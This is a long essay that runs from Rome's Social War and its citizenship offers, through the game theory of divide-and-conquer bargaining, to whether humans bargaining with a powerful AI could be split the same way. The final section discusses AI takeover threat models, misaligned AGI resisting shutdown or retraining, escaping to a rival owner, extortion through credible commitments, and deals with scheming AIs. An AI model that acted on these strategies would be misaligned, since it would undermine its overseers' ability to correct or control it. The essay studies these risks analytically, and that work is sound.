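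Appian says that this offer of citizenship made loyal allies more loyal, steadied those who were wavering and softened the enemy by giving them hope of the same treatment. The Etruscans gladly accepted. The rebels on the Adriatic side had not heard that they had, and sent 15,000 men over the mountains to help a revolt that was already fading. The Roman commander Gnaeus Pompeius Strabo killed 5,000 of them, and half of the rest died on the winter march home, with only acorns to eat. The summaries of Livy's history record that the Umbrians and Etruscans did revolt and that Roman officers defeated them, so the offer probably cut short a revolt in some towns rather than preventing one altogether.

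It is uncertain whether the law of 90 also covered rebels. Velleius Paterculus, whose ancestor raised the loyal Hirpinian legion, writes that Rome recovered its strength by gradually giving citizenship to those who had not taken up arms or had laid them down early. Most modern scholars think the law itself covered only loyal allies. Loredana Cappelletti argues that it was open even to peoples still fighting, because Rome was losing and wanted peace quickly. She asks why Rome would have made such a concession to allies who were already helping it. The Etruscans are a good answer, since they were still allies when the Senate sent them the decree but might not have remained so.

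A second law, the *lex Plautia Papiria* of 89, allowed individuals to apply for citizenship. According to Cicero's defence of the poet Archias, a man had to be on the rolls of an allied community, live in Italy, and report to a praetor within sixty days. A citizen of a rebel town could therefore try to make his own peace with Rome without waiting for his neighbours, although it is unclear how many did so while the fighting continued.

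Roman armies meanwhile dealt with the rebels one people at a time. The citizens of Aeclanum, a Hirpinian town, asked Lucius Cornelius Sulla for time to consider while they waited for Lucanian help. He burned the town's wooden walls and plundered it. He spared the other Hirpinian towns that surrendered, and soon all of them had. Pompeius Strabo subdued the Marsi, Marrucini and Vestini. The rebel government abandoned Corfinium for Aesernia, freed and armed about 20,000 slaves, and asked King Mithridates of Pontus, on the Black Sea, to invade Italy. He answered that he would come once he had conquered Asia. By 88 only some of the Samnites and Lucanians still held out.

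Rome limited the new citizens' voting power. Each tribe cast one vote in the assembly, however many members it had. Appian reports that the Romans put the Italians into ten new tribes, which voted after the existing thirty-five, while Velleius says there were eight new tribes. On Appian's figures, a majority was 23 of 45, so the old tribes could settle a question before the Italians voted. Cappelletti and Pittia, in *Introduction générale*, estimate that the war led to a citizen body two to two and a half times its former size. The newcomers would therefore have been at least half the citizens, but with only ten of the 45 votes.

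Appian thought that the Italians either missed this at first or were satisfied with what they had. In 88 the tribune Publius Sulpicius proposed distributing the new citizens fairly among all the tribes, and old and new citizens fought in the streets with sticks and stones. Sulpicius also transferred the command against Mithridates from Sulla to Marius, and Sulla marched on Rome. Marius's side probably granted the fair distribution in 87, but the censors did not properly register most of the new citizens until 70.

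### Citizenship or independence?

The ancient writers mostly say that the allies fought to become Romans. Brunt made the classic modern case for this in *Italian Aims at the Time of the Social War* (first published in 1965), arguing that the allies wanted a share of political power and that Rome had succeeded in unifying them in sentiment.

Henrik Mouritsen challenged this account in *Italian Unification* (1998). He argued that the rebels wanted to recover their autonomy and had shown little desire for citizenship in the second century. He thought historians had mistaken the war's outcome for its purpose, and he called Mommsen's treatment of the "Italian question" "teleology elevated to hermeneutic method" (quoted in *The Romanisation of Italy in the 2nd c. B. C.*, 2002). According to the encyclopedia article *Social War (91–88 BC)*, he also suspected that the Latin demand of 340 in Livy,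 for a division of offices between the two sides, reflects what the Italians really wanted in 91.

The rebel state is the best evidence for Mouritsen's view. People who wanted only to join Rome had no obvious need for another capital, and the image of the bull trampling the wolf suggests hostility to Rome. In a speech from the period, preserved in a handbook of rhetoric, the speaker also accuses the allies of planning to destroy Rome. Bradley discounts this accusation because the speaker was prosecuting Romans for having helped the allies.

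Bradley's best evidence on the other side comes from a speech Cicero gave about negotiating with enemies. Cicero was speaking more than forty years after the war, but he had been present when Pompeius Strabo met the rebel general Vettius Scato between their camps. He recalled that Scato called himself a friend at heart and an enemy by necessity, and that the allies wanted to be received into the Roman state, not to take it from the Romans.

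The rebels' behaviour suggests that their aims changed and that they did not all want the same thing. Citizenship was probably their main demand until the Senate turned away their ambassadors. After that they needed a government to fight the war, and some may have come to prefer governing themselves. We cannot tell what they wanted from Rome's offers of citizenship, because the offers coincided with Roman victories, and a beaten people might accept citizenship without ever having wanted it. The Samnites, who fought on longest, are the most likely to have wanted independence.

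Some allies wanted neither. Cappelletti and Pittia point out that remaining an ally was a third possibility, with its own advantages. Cicero mentions in his speech for Balbus that when the law of 90 offered citizenship to Heraclea and Naples, many people there preferred the freedom they had under their treaties.

### What ended separate dealing

Rome had dealt with its allies separately for almost 250 years before a large group of them combined against it. The Latins never combined on that scale. Only Fregellae and Venusia rebelled, 34 years apart. The bans of 338 explain little of the Latins' failure to combine so long afterward, and most of the peoples who did combine had probably never been under them.

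In the years after 338, Setia, Tibur and Velitrae would have struggled to find one demand that suited them all. By 91, Roman citizenship protected a man from flogging, carried no regular tax and gave him access to the profits of an empire, and Rome had refused it to nearly all its allies alike. A Marsian landowner, a Samnite officer and a merchant on Delos could therefore all ask for the same thing. Rome broke up their coalition by granting citizenship, first to the loyal allies and then to others as they gave in. Within a few years, almost all its Italian allies south of the Po had become citizens.

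## Why do weaker parties lose when they bargain one at a time?

In 90 BC Rome weakened a coalition by offering citizenship to the allies that had not yet joined it. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have explained why offers like this can succeed even when the weaker parties would all do better if they all refused. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a small invented example.

### Three towns and a strong power

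A strong power demands that towns A, B and C submit. A town that submits loses 10, which the power gains. A town that resists and fails loses 30. If all three resist, they succeed and lose nothing, but if even one submits, any town that resists fails.

Suppose first that the power offers no bribes. If A expects B and C to resist, A should resist too, because it will lose nothing instead of 10. If A expects either of them to submit, A should also submit, and lose 10 instead of 30. "All resist" and "all submit" are both stable, since no town can do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

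The outcome depends on what each town expects of the others. If A puts the probability that both B and C will resist at p, its expected loss from resisting is 30(1 − p), which is below 10 only if p is more than two-thirds. If A has to guess about each neighbour separately, it must think each is more than about 82 percent likely to resist for resistance to be the better choice. With ten towns, that figure rises to about 96 percent.

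A council could provide that confidence even if it could not enforce anything. In this example, a town that means to submit loses 10 whatever the others do, so it has no reason to lie about its plans. Promises are less trustworthy in a real war, where a town might want its neighbours to keep the enemy busy while it makes its own peace.

Now suppose the power publicly offers A 11 to submit. A comes out 1 ahead, which is better than it could do by resisting, so it accepts. B and C can no longer resist successfully, and they submit without being paid. The power takes 30, spends 11 and keeps 19. A council doesn't help here, because A prefers the bribe even if A is certain that B and C would resist.

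The power has to buy more towns if fewer are needed for successful resistance:

| Towns needed to resist successfully | Towns the power must pay | It takes | It spends | It keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Any two | 2 | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Any one | 3 | 30 | 33 | −3 |

If any two towns can hold out together, bribing A is not enough, because B and C can still resist. The power must also bribe B, and it still gains. Bribery is unprofitable only when each town can defend itself alone.

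### Asking the towns in turn

Suppose the power asks A, then B, then C, and each answer is public and final. Resistance again needs all three. If the power offers no bribes, the towns resist successfully. Once A and B have refused, C knows that its refusal will complete the resistance, so it refuses. B can foresee this and A can foresee both, so they refuse too.

Bribes reverse the result. Assume the power gains nothing from a town it has to fight. If A refuses, the power can still pay B 11 to submit, and C will then submit unpaid. The power takes 20 from B and C, a net gain of 9, while A loses 30. A can foresee this, so it submits at the start, B and C follow, and the power takes 30 without paying anyone.

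Bargaining one at a time does not always hurt weaker parties. It hurts them most when the stronger side can also offer different terms to different towns.

### Exclusive contracts

*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) applied this kind of reasoning to contracts in which customers promise a monopolist not to buy from its rivals. Chicago School scholars had argued that a monopolist could not profit from using such contracts to keep rivals out. A monopoly price costs customers more than it earns the seller, so the seller could not afford to compensate them for signing. But this argument assumes that one customer's refusal to sign is enough to attract a rival.

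Rasmusen and colleagues assumed instead that a rival needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs. If there are 100 customers and a rival needs 15, the monopolist needs to sign up only 86. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, because no rival will come anyway. As in the towns' case without bribes, two outcomes can be stable, everyone signing or nobody signing.

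They also worked through a case in which the monopolist approaches customers in turn. It needs 90 of the 100 to sign, earns 10 from each customer if it keeps the rival out, and would have to pay 14 to compensate each one. Paying 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the total profit of 1,000. But if it has already paid 70 customers, at a cost of 980, it would then pay another 20, since that costs 280 and secures 300 from the remaining 30. The next ten customers realise that holding out is pointless and sign for nothing. Once it is clear that the plan will succeed, even the first 70 will sign for nothing.

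The economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston later corrected parts of this analysis. Rasmusen and colleagues accepted the improvements in a 2000 reply and maintained that such contracts can be profitable, but only under limited conditions.

In *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, Segal (2003) asked what happens when a party contracting separately with many others cannot steer them towards the outcome it prefers, or cannot offer them different contracts. With the three towns, a power that can make each town expect the others to submit keeps 30 without paying a bribe. If it cannot control their expectations, it can pay A and keep 19. If it must also make all three the same offer, it would have to spend 33 to be sure of taking 30, so it cannot guarantee itself a profit.

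When the weaker parties differ, the stronger one must also decide whom to approach first. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, solves this for a large class of cases. The best scheme ranks the parties by a weight based on how their choices affect one another. The stronger party offers the first party terms that it does best to accept whatever the rest do, offers the second terms that it does best to accept given that the first has accepted, and so on down the list.

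Laboratory experiments broadly support the theory. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) found that when the seller had to make every buyer the same offer, letting the buyers talk to each other made the seller less likely to exclude rivals. When the buyers could talk, letting the seller make unequal offers made exclusion more likely. *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014) reports that sellers who made their offers in sequence excluded rivals significantly more often than those who made them all at once. The stakes in these games were modest, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to the incentives in a laboratory than of how a frightened town would respond.

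### Other ways to divide people

In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) point out that the maxim in their title covers several related tactics, including sabotaging communication, paying bribes and imposing penalties. They sort these tactics by whether the weaker parties are in a stag hunt or a repeated prisoners' dilemma.

In a prisoners' dilemma, each party gains by deserting even when it is sure the others won't. Cooperation can survive only if the parties meet again and deserters are worse off later. Suppose cooperation saves each town 10 a year, and a deserter gains an extra 5 once but loses the 10 in every later year. A town will stay with the others if it values each year at least a third as much as the year before. If the power raises the one-time gain from deserting to 20, the required fraction rises to two-thirds.

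Cutting communication between the towns hurts them in both situations. In a stag hunt, they can no longer reassure one another. In a repeated prisoners' dilemma, they may not find out which town deserted, so they cannot punish it.

Posner and his co-authors also discuss when dividing people is good for society, and breaking up a price-fixing cartel is an obvious case. Lawsuits are more mixed. In *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*, Spier and Che study a defendant facing several plaintiffs when going to court has fixed costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three plaintiffs have claims worth 10 each and would share legal costs of 18. A joint trial would leave each with 4, so the defendant can settle with the first for that amount. The other two would now pay 9 each in costs, so the second settles for 1. The third would have to pay all 18 to win 10, so he gets nothing. The defendant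 pays 5 in total, although the three claims were worth 12 after costs. Spier and Che find that the problem is worse with more plaintiffs or with offers made in sequence, although more cases settle and the parties spend less on litigation.

Rulers can also make challengers pay for the bribes. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, 2004) describes a ruler who taxes two groups heavily and would fall if they united. If one group calls for his removal, he threatens to tax it even more and give the money to the other. Neither group dares to move first, so he exploits both and never has to carry out the threat. In the three-town example, if the 30 were a fine that the power could collect, it could pay the other two towns 11 each and still have 8 left. According to the paper, foreign aid and income from natural resources make this strategy easier because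 they give a ruler more money for bribes. The strategy seems less plausible where a ruler has often broken such promises, since a group that helps him today may be the next one he taxes.

*What's at Stake in the American Empire Debate* (Nexon and Wright, 2007) argues that empires rule through local intermediaries and make a distinctive contract with each periphery. A passage quoted in the discussion of Farrell (2007), *Cooley on Nexon/Wright on Empires*, describes the ideal empire as a "rimless" hub-and-spoke system, in which the core has ties to every periphery but the peripheries are cut off from one another. Towns isolated in this way have trouble comparing terms or promising each other help. They may also want different things, since each has made its own bargain. But the core can connect the peripheries by accident, as Rome did by making its allies serve in the same armies for generations.

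### Doubt about who is next

A bystander may also stay out because it doubts that it is in danger. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models an attacker who moves against one victim while another watches. If the second victim knew that it was next, it would join the fight, and the first would resist because help was coming. But the attacker may have a grievance only against the first, so the second cannot be sure that it is next.

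In one numerical example, the bystander helps the victim only if it thinks it has at least a 60 percent chance of being attacked next. Increasing the losses an attacker suffers by attacking can backfire. An attacker willing to accept large losses probably has some special reason for wanting this victim, so the bystander worries less about being next. If the attacker's possible gain from each victim ranges from 0 to 1, a loss of between 0.2 and 0.25 deters every attack. Just above 0.25, the bystander can reasonably stay out, and the probability of an attack jumps from zero to about 94 percent.

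The size of the jump depends on the numbers chosen, but the mechanism is believable. Che and colleagues cite Hitler's 1938 demand for the Sudetenland, which he presented as a limited claim on behalf of ethnic Germans.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is a binding promise by each town to forfeit a deposit if it submits. With a deposit of 5, the power has to pay A more than 15 instead of more than 10. Once the deposit passes 20, the power would have to pay more than 30 to buy a single town, so the bribe is no longer worthwhile. A town would then also rather resist alone and lose 30 than submit and lose the 10 plus its deposit.

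In the model of Che and colleagues, a mutual-defence treaty can work if the penalty for staying out is large enough, even if the bystander doesn't believe it will be attacked next. Such a treaty is hard to enforce because a town that has submitted to a strong power may be beyond its old partners' reach. The rebels of 91 BC exchanged hostages, so a town that defected would at least have left people in its partners' hands. A binding promise can also commit everyone to a hopeless war.

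Some alliances even make it easier to divide weaker parties. Che and colleagues show that a non-aggression treaty between the attacker and a bystander can reassure the bystander, leaving the first victim without help. An alliance among later victims can have the same effect. If B expects C's help when B is attacked, B has less reason to risk anything for A, the first victim.

An equal-treatment clause, which obliges the strong party to offer everyone the same terms, would stop the power from winning over A with a special offer. The towns would still be in a stag hunt, though, and might all submit because they don't trust each other to resist. This is why Landeo and Spier's finding about communication matters, and why the clause and a council work better together than either does alone. The same terms can also burden towns unequally, since a ban on warships makes no difference to an inland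 town.

Public terms help the towns compare offers and notice when one of them has deserted. But they also make the bribe to A effective, because B and C submit once they know about it. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) finds that divide-and-conquer offers can work when everyone sees them but not when they are private, provided that a party who receives a surprising offer does not change its guess about what the others received. In the example, suppose B and C submitted because they assumed A had taken a secret bribe. The power could quietly offer A nothing, and A would submit anyway because B and C were going to, so a secret bribe would waste money. Even when offers are secret, however, the towns may still all submit out of mistrust.

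A shared institution can do more than pass on information. If a council could bind all three towns by majority vote, the power would have to buy two votes instead of one, though by the figures above it would still profit. A common treasury could protect the towns better. B and C lose 20 between them when A deserts, so they would be willing to pay A up to 20 to stay. The power cannot offer A more than 30 without losing money, and A loses 10 by submitting, so A gains at most 20 by deserting. B and C can therefore match any bribe that would leave the power with a profit.

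But then A has a reason to threaten desertion just to get paid. Rasmusen and colleagues note a similar danger for the monopolist if it cannot make take-it-or-leave-it offers, because customers whose signatures are crucial can then demand all of its profit. A council that requires unanimity gives every member this leverage, and it also lets the stronger power block a decision by bribing a single delegate.

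### How well does this fit Latium?

The towns in the example can still refuse, which makes the theory a poor fit for the settlement of 338 BC in one basic respect. The Latins had already fought together and lost by the time the Senate set its terms, so Rome did not need to bribe Lanuvium to abandon Aricia.

The example also assumes that united towns always win. Suppose instead that they win with probability s and lose 30 each if they fail. Their expected loss is then 30(1 − s), so resisting together is better than submitting only if s is more than two-thirds. After the defeats of 340 and 339, few Latins can have thought their chances were that good. If s is lower than two-thirds, towns should submit even if they trust each other completely, and a council could only help them submit together.

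Most of Rome's terms were not bribes either. A bribe has to leave a town better off than successful resistance would have, and full citizenship was mostly a penalty in 338. The yearly income of Capua's horsemen is closer to a bribe, since it came from the other Campanians, much as the ruler in Acemoglu and his co-authors' model pays one group with another's money. But no source says that Rome promised the horsemen anything before the fighting, so the income may have been a reward instead, though it would have shown other aristocrats what loyalty could earn.

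The theory is more useful for the decades after 338, when each ally had to decide whether a new revolt was worth the risk. To revolt first, a town needed to be very confident that its neighbours would follow, and the ban on councils made that confidence harder to gain. In the example, the power can't afford to pay every town because all its gains come from the towns. But Rome's gains came increasingly from other peoples, so it could reward all its allies at once with a share of the plunder.

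Fregellae's revolt in 125 BC may illustrate the doubt Che and colleagues describe. Rome had not destroyed a Latin colony in living memory, so the other Latins could easily have seen the revolt as a quarrel between Rome and one town. They may equally have been afraid or content, and no surviving source explains why they stayed out.

The citizenship law of 90 BC fits the example best, because Rome made a public, valuable and at first selective offer while the rebels could still hope to win. The later course of the war fits less well. In the example, B and C should give in for nothing once A has taken its bribe, but some of the rebels fought on, and nearly all of them eventually got citizenship too. Rome could grant it to them because extending citizenship was a far smaller burden than continuing the war.

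## Could people bargaining with a powerful AI be divided in the same way?

A small force can sometimes conquer a much larger society with the help of allies inside it. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued from three early sixteenth-century conquests that an AI might take over the world in much the same way. He was answering people who thought an AI would first have to be stronger than everyone else combined.

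### Conquest with local allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too. Francisco Pizarro reached Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an Inca civil war. He captured the emperor, gave orders through him for some months, and later allied with some Inca generals. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, but by 1513 he had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean, again with local help.

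Kokotajlo imagines a future conflict between humans with AI advisers and humans without them. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers.

The conquistadors were divided too, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the Spaniards off against each other. He attributes this partly to the Spaniards' cunning and experience but "mostly other things", which he does not specify. This is a serious gap, because his comparison depends on why one side split and the other held together. He simply expects AIs to coordinate well, even while competing fiercely.

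Matthew Barnett, replying to the essay, argued that Old World diseases were the main reason Europeans were able to conquer the Americas. He pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso, and that even if it had killed 90 percent of the Aztecs and Incas, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Barnett thought that a society that loses that many people stops functioning, so the number of survivors matters little.

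Kokotajlo withdrew his initial caveat about "times of chaos" after reading three history books. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors* he checked his claims against a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history and concluded that Cortés had controlled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. This answers the caveat fairly well for Mexico but less well for Peru, where the epidemic had helped start the civil war.

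A reader of that follow-up objected that Cortés and Pizarro had relied on local allies to bring down fairly new and very unpopular empires. The Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, whom the reader considered more resilient because they were more fragmented. Division can therefore also protect people, since an invader cannot capture a whole region by seizing one ruler.

Cortés's allies also had their own reasons to fight. His position in 1519 was more like Hannibal's than Rome's, because he was an outsider trying to break up someone else's alliance, though he succeeded and Hannibal failed. The case is good evidence that a newcomer can exploit old quarrels, but it provides little evidence about whether a power can create new ones by offering different terms.

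### Peace through many small contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein see separate bargains as a way to keep the peace. Their paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that are at least as capable as people and can carry out long-term plans. They expect such systems to be misaligned, that is, to pursue goals people do not want.

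Under current law an AI is its owner's property. A company will want to shut down or retrain a misaligned system, and the system will want to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict with invented payoffs:

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoners' dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000. A contract not to fight would not help, because if one side broke it and won, the other would have no court left to sue in.

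They propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing power to use as it liked, a bargain small enough for a court to enforce. In their example, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

Their claim that adding impatience to the model would generally just mean more exchanges isn't quite right. If each side values every exchange slightly less than the one before, the total can reach 5,000 only when each exchange is worth at least 99.94 percent as much as the last. That condition is easy to meet with billions of quick exchanges, but not with a few slow ones.

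Trade turns the conflict into a stag hunt, in which peace and mutual attack are both stable. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate. Separate contracts are a safeguard in this model because they give both sides something to lose by fighting.

### What changes if humanity is many players

Salib and Goldstein treat "humans" as one player and "AIs" as another, much as models of war often treat each state as one player, and they acknowledge that this is a simplification. There is little formal work on more realistic versions. *From Conflict to Coexistence* describes their paper as a notable exception in a field with almost no game-theoretic models of humans and AGI.

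The paper already describes conflicts of interest between humans. The company that shuts down an AI benefits, but anyone who might take its side risks retaliation. The paper also mentions that an AI might try to escape to its owner's competitor in exchange for resources or some freedom. A company that expected this would have a reason to offer the AI better terms first.

Small contracts can also harm people who did not sign them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 owners each have computing power to sell. A sale earns the owner 3, but once 60 have sold, the AI no longer needs any of them and every owner loses 50. If all the others are selling, an owner who refuses still loses the 50 and misses out on the 3. So all 100 sell, and each ends up 47 worse off. They could avoid this by stopping at 59, but only if they knew how many had already sold and agreed on who would hold back.

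Salib and Goldstein see part of this danger. They accept that contracts could let a moderately powerful AI gather enough resources to stop needing or fearing humans. They propose attaching duties to the AI's rights, such as a ban on buying weapons or political influence and a requirement to report how it uses its computing power. The owners in the example would learn from these reports how close they were to 60. But the duties would have to apply everywhere, or the AI could do business in the country with the weakest rules.

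*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses assurance contracts, which bind each signer only if enough others sign. In the example, a promise not to sell could take effect once 41 owners had made it. An owner whose signature was needed to reach 41 would give up 3 to avoid losing 50, though every owner would rather have someone else sign. The paper also suggests that AI agents running companies could promise not to build systems above certain capability limits without adequate safeguards, as long as others promised the same.

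States could in principle make the same promise, but Salib and Goldstein mention geostrategic barriers to an outright ban on dangerous AIs. Binding promises can also help the stronger side. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems that can make credible commitments could use them for extortion. An AI might, for instance, commit to punishing the first state that joined a coalition against it.

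Sanctions also depend on joint action. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. It buys the zinc instead of stealing it only if it expects punishment, and humans will punish it only if they lose less by doing so than by letting the theft go. If the AI robbed a single country, that country might lack the resources to punish it alone, while its neighbours might doubt that they were next.

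### Losing ground without a fight

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues that even a peaceful bargain could leave humans worse off than they were before AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and a strong AI could make that outcome very bad for humans.

Suppose humans need 30 percent of all resources to live as well as before, and that this is also enough to keep them productive. An AI with no concern for them will leave them that much only if it would be less than 70 percent as productive without them. If it doesn't need them at all, then to keep that share they must be able to destroy more than 30 percent of what it could produce. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable, until humans can rely only on the AI caring about them.

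Most of Mohseni's results treat humanity as one party, but division would probably weaken it sooner. If any one of ten countries could supply everything the AI needed, the AI would depend on humans as a whole but not on any particular country. The ten could then undercut each other until they were asking for very little in return.

An example from Salib and Goldstein shows how division could affect the terms even if nobody fought. They imagine a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and in which each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting would then get each side 40 percent of the original resources on average, so neither will accept less in a settlement. If division cut the humans' chance of winning to a quarter, they would have to accept anything above 20 percent, while the AI could insist on 60.

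### When everyone has a separate agent

Researchers can already test one part of the problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group with teams in which each person had their own agent. It tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in four settings where people had to share something scarce. Only some of the teams could exchange messages.

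The table gives their results for three settings. The first figure in each cell is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the second is for its Claude Sonnet 5. The percentages show the value achieved as a share of the best possible value, except for the clinic, where they show how often the agents both booked an urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient who had to move.

| What people shared | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could communicate |
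|---|---|---|
| A research computing budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Testing time before a software release | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| A full clinic calendar | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

In the fourth setting, which covered group food orders and travel bookings, the single agent met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Without messages, the teams sharing a computing budget fell to 7 and 2 percent.

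Communication often failed to solve the problem. At the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, silent teams did at least as well as talking ones for every model but one. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had the message in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time. Agents in larger teams also left more of the work to others. As computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

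Paliskara and colleagues also found that adding a team leader improved the computing teams at every size. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, the smaller teams outperformed the single agent. At the clinic, better instructions alone raised both Claude models above 90 percent. Separate representation could therefore work, but the agents needed clear priorities and a reason to act on what they heard.

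The study is only indirect evidence about bargaining with a powerful AI, because the agents were working for people and no stronger party was trying to divide them. But it shows that a group can do badly simply because everyone has separate representation. If a single agent represented everyone, though, whoever controlled it could favour some users over others.

### AIs could be divided too

Recent proposals for deals with AIs mostly put humans in the stronger position. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), in *Making deals with early schemers*, suggest paying misaligned AIs to reveal themselves and cooperate. An early schemer is an AI that conspires against its developers but is too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. It may have no better option than a deal, and its help could prevent a takeover by a more dangerous AI built later. An AI that could already take over would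 probably refuse a deal.

This is closer to what Rome did than anything in Salib and Goldstein's plan, because it offers one potential opponent separate terms before it can join a stronger one. The main difficulty is getting the AI to trust the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that AIs are poorly placed to judge an offer, since humans control so much of what they see. Developers also routinely lie to them in tests. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* therefore recommends that companies state early and publicly when they intend to tell AIs the truth. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon, so that they do not depend on long-term promises.

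Such deals assume that AIs have different interests. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies with identical goals would act as one decision-maker if they could coordinate. A deal with one copy would then not separate it from the rest. Partly for this reason, Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce.

### How the position differs from Latium's

The Latins faced a single power, Rome, which had already beaten them when it set its terms. No war has settled the terms between humans and AI, and humans still own the computers that AI runs on. Bribes and threats therefore matter more than they did in 338 BC, because people can still refuse to cooperate, which gives an AI a reason to buy or coerce their agreement.

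Humans also have states, courts and police, while the Latins had only a council that met from time to time. Salib and Goldstein stress that law coordinates millions of people who never meet, because judges and officials enforce it by default. This is an advantage within a country. But between countries, no court can compel a state to keep its promises, and an AI could make its offers to several governments at once.

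The balance of power could also change much faster than it did in Italy. Mohseni, like Salib and Goldstein, draws on the idea that a side which is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. The weaker its partners expect to become, the more reason they have to act early. An agreement among people about what they will sell to an AI is therefore most valuable while the AI still needs to buy from them.
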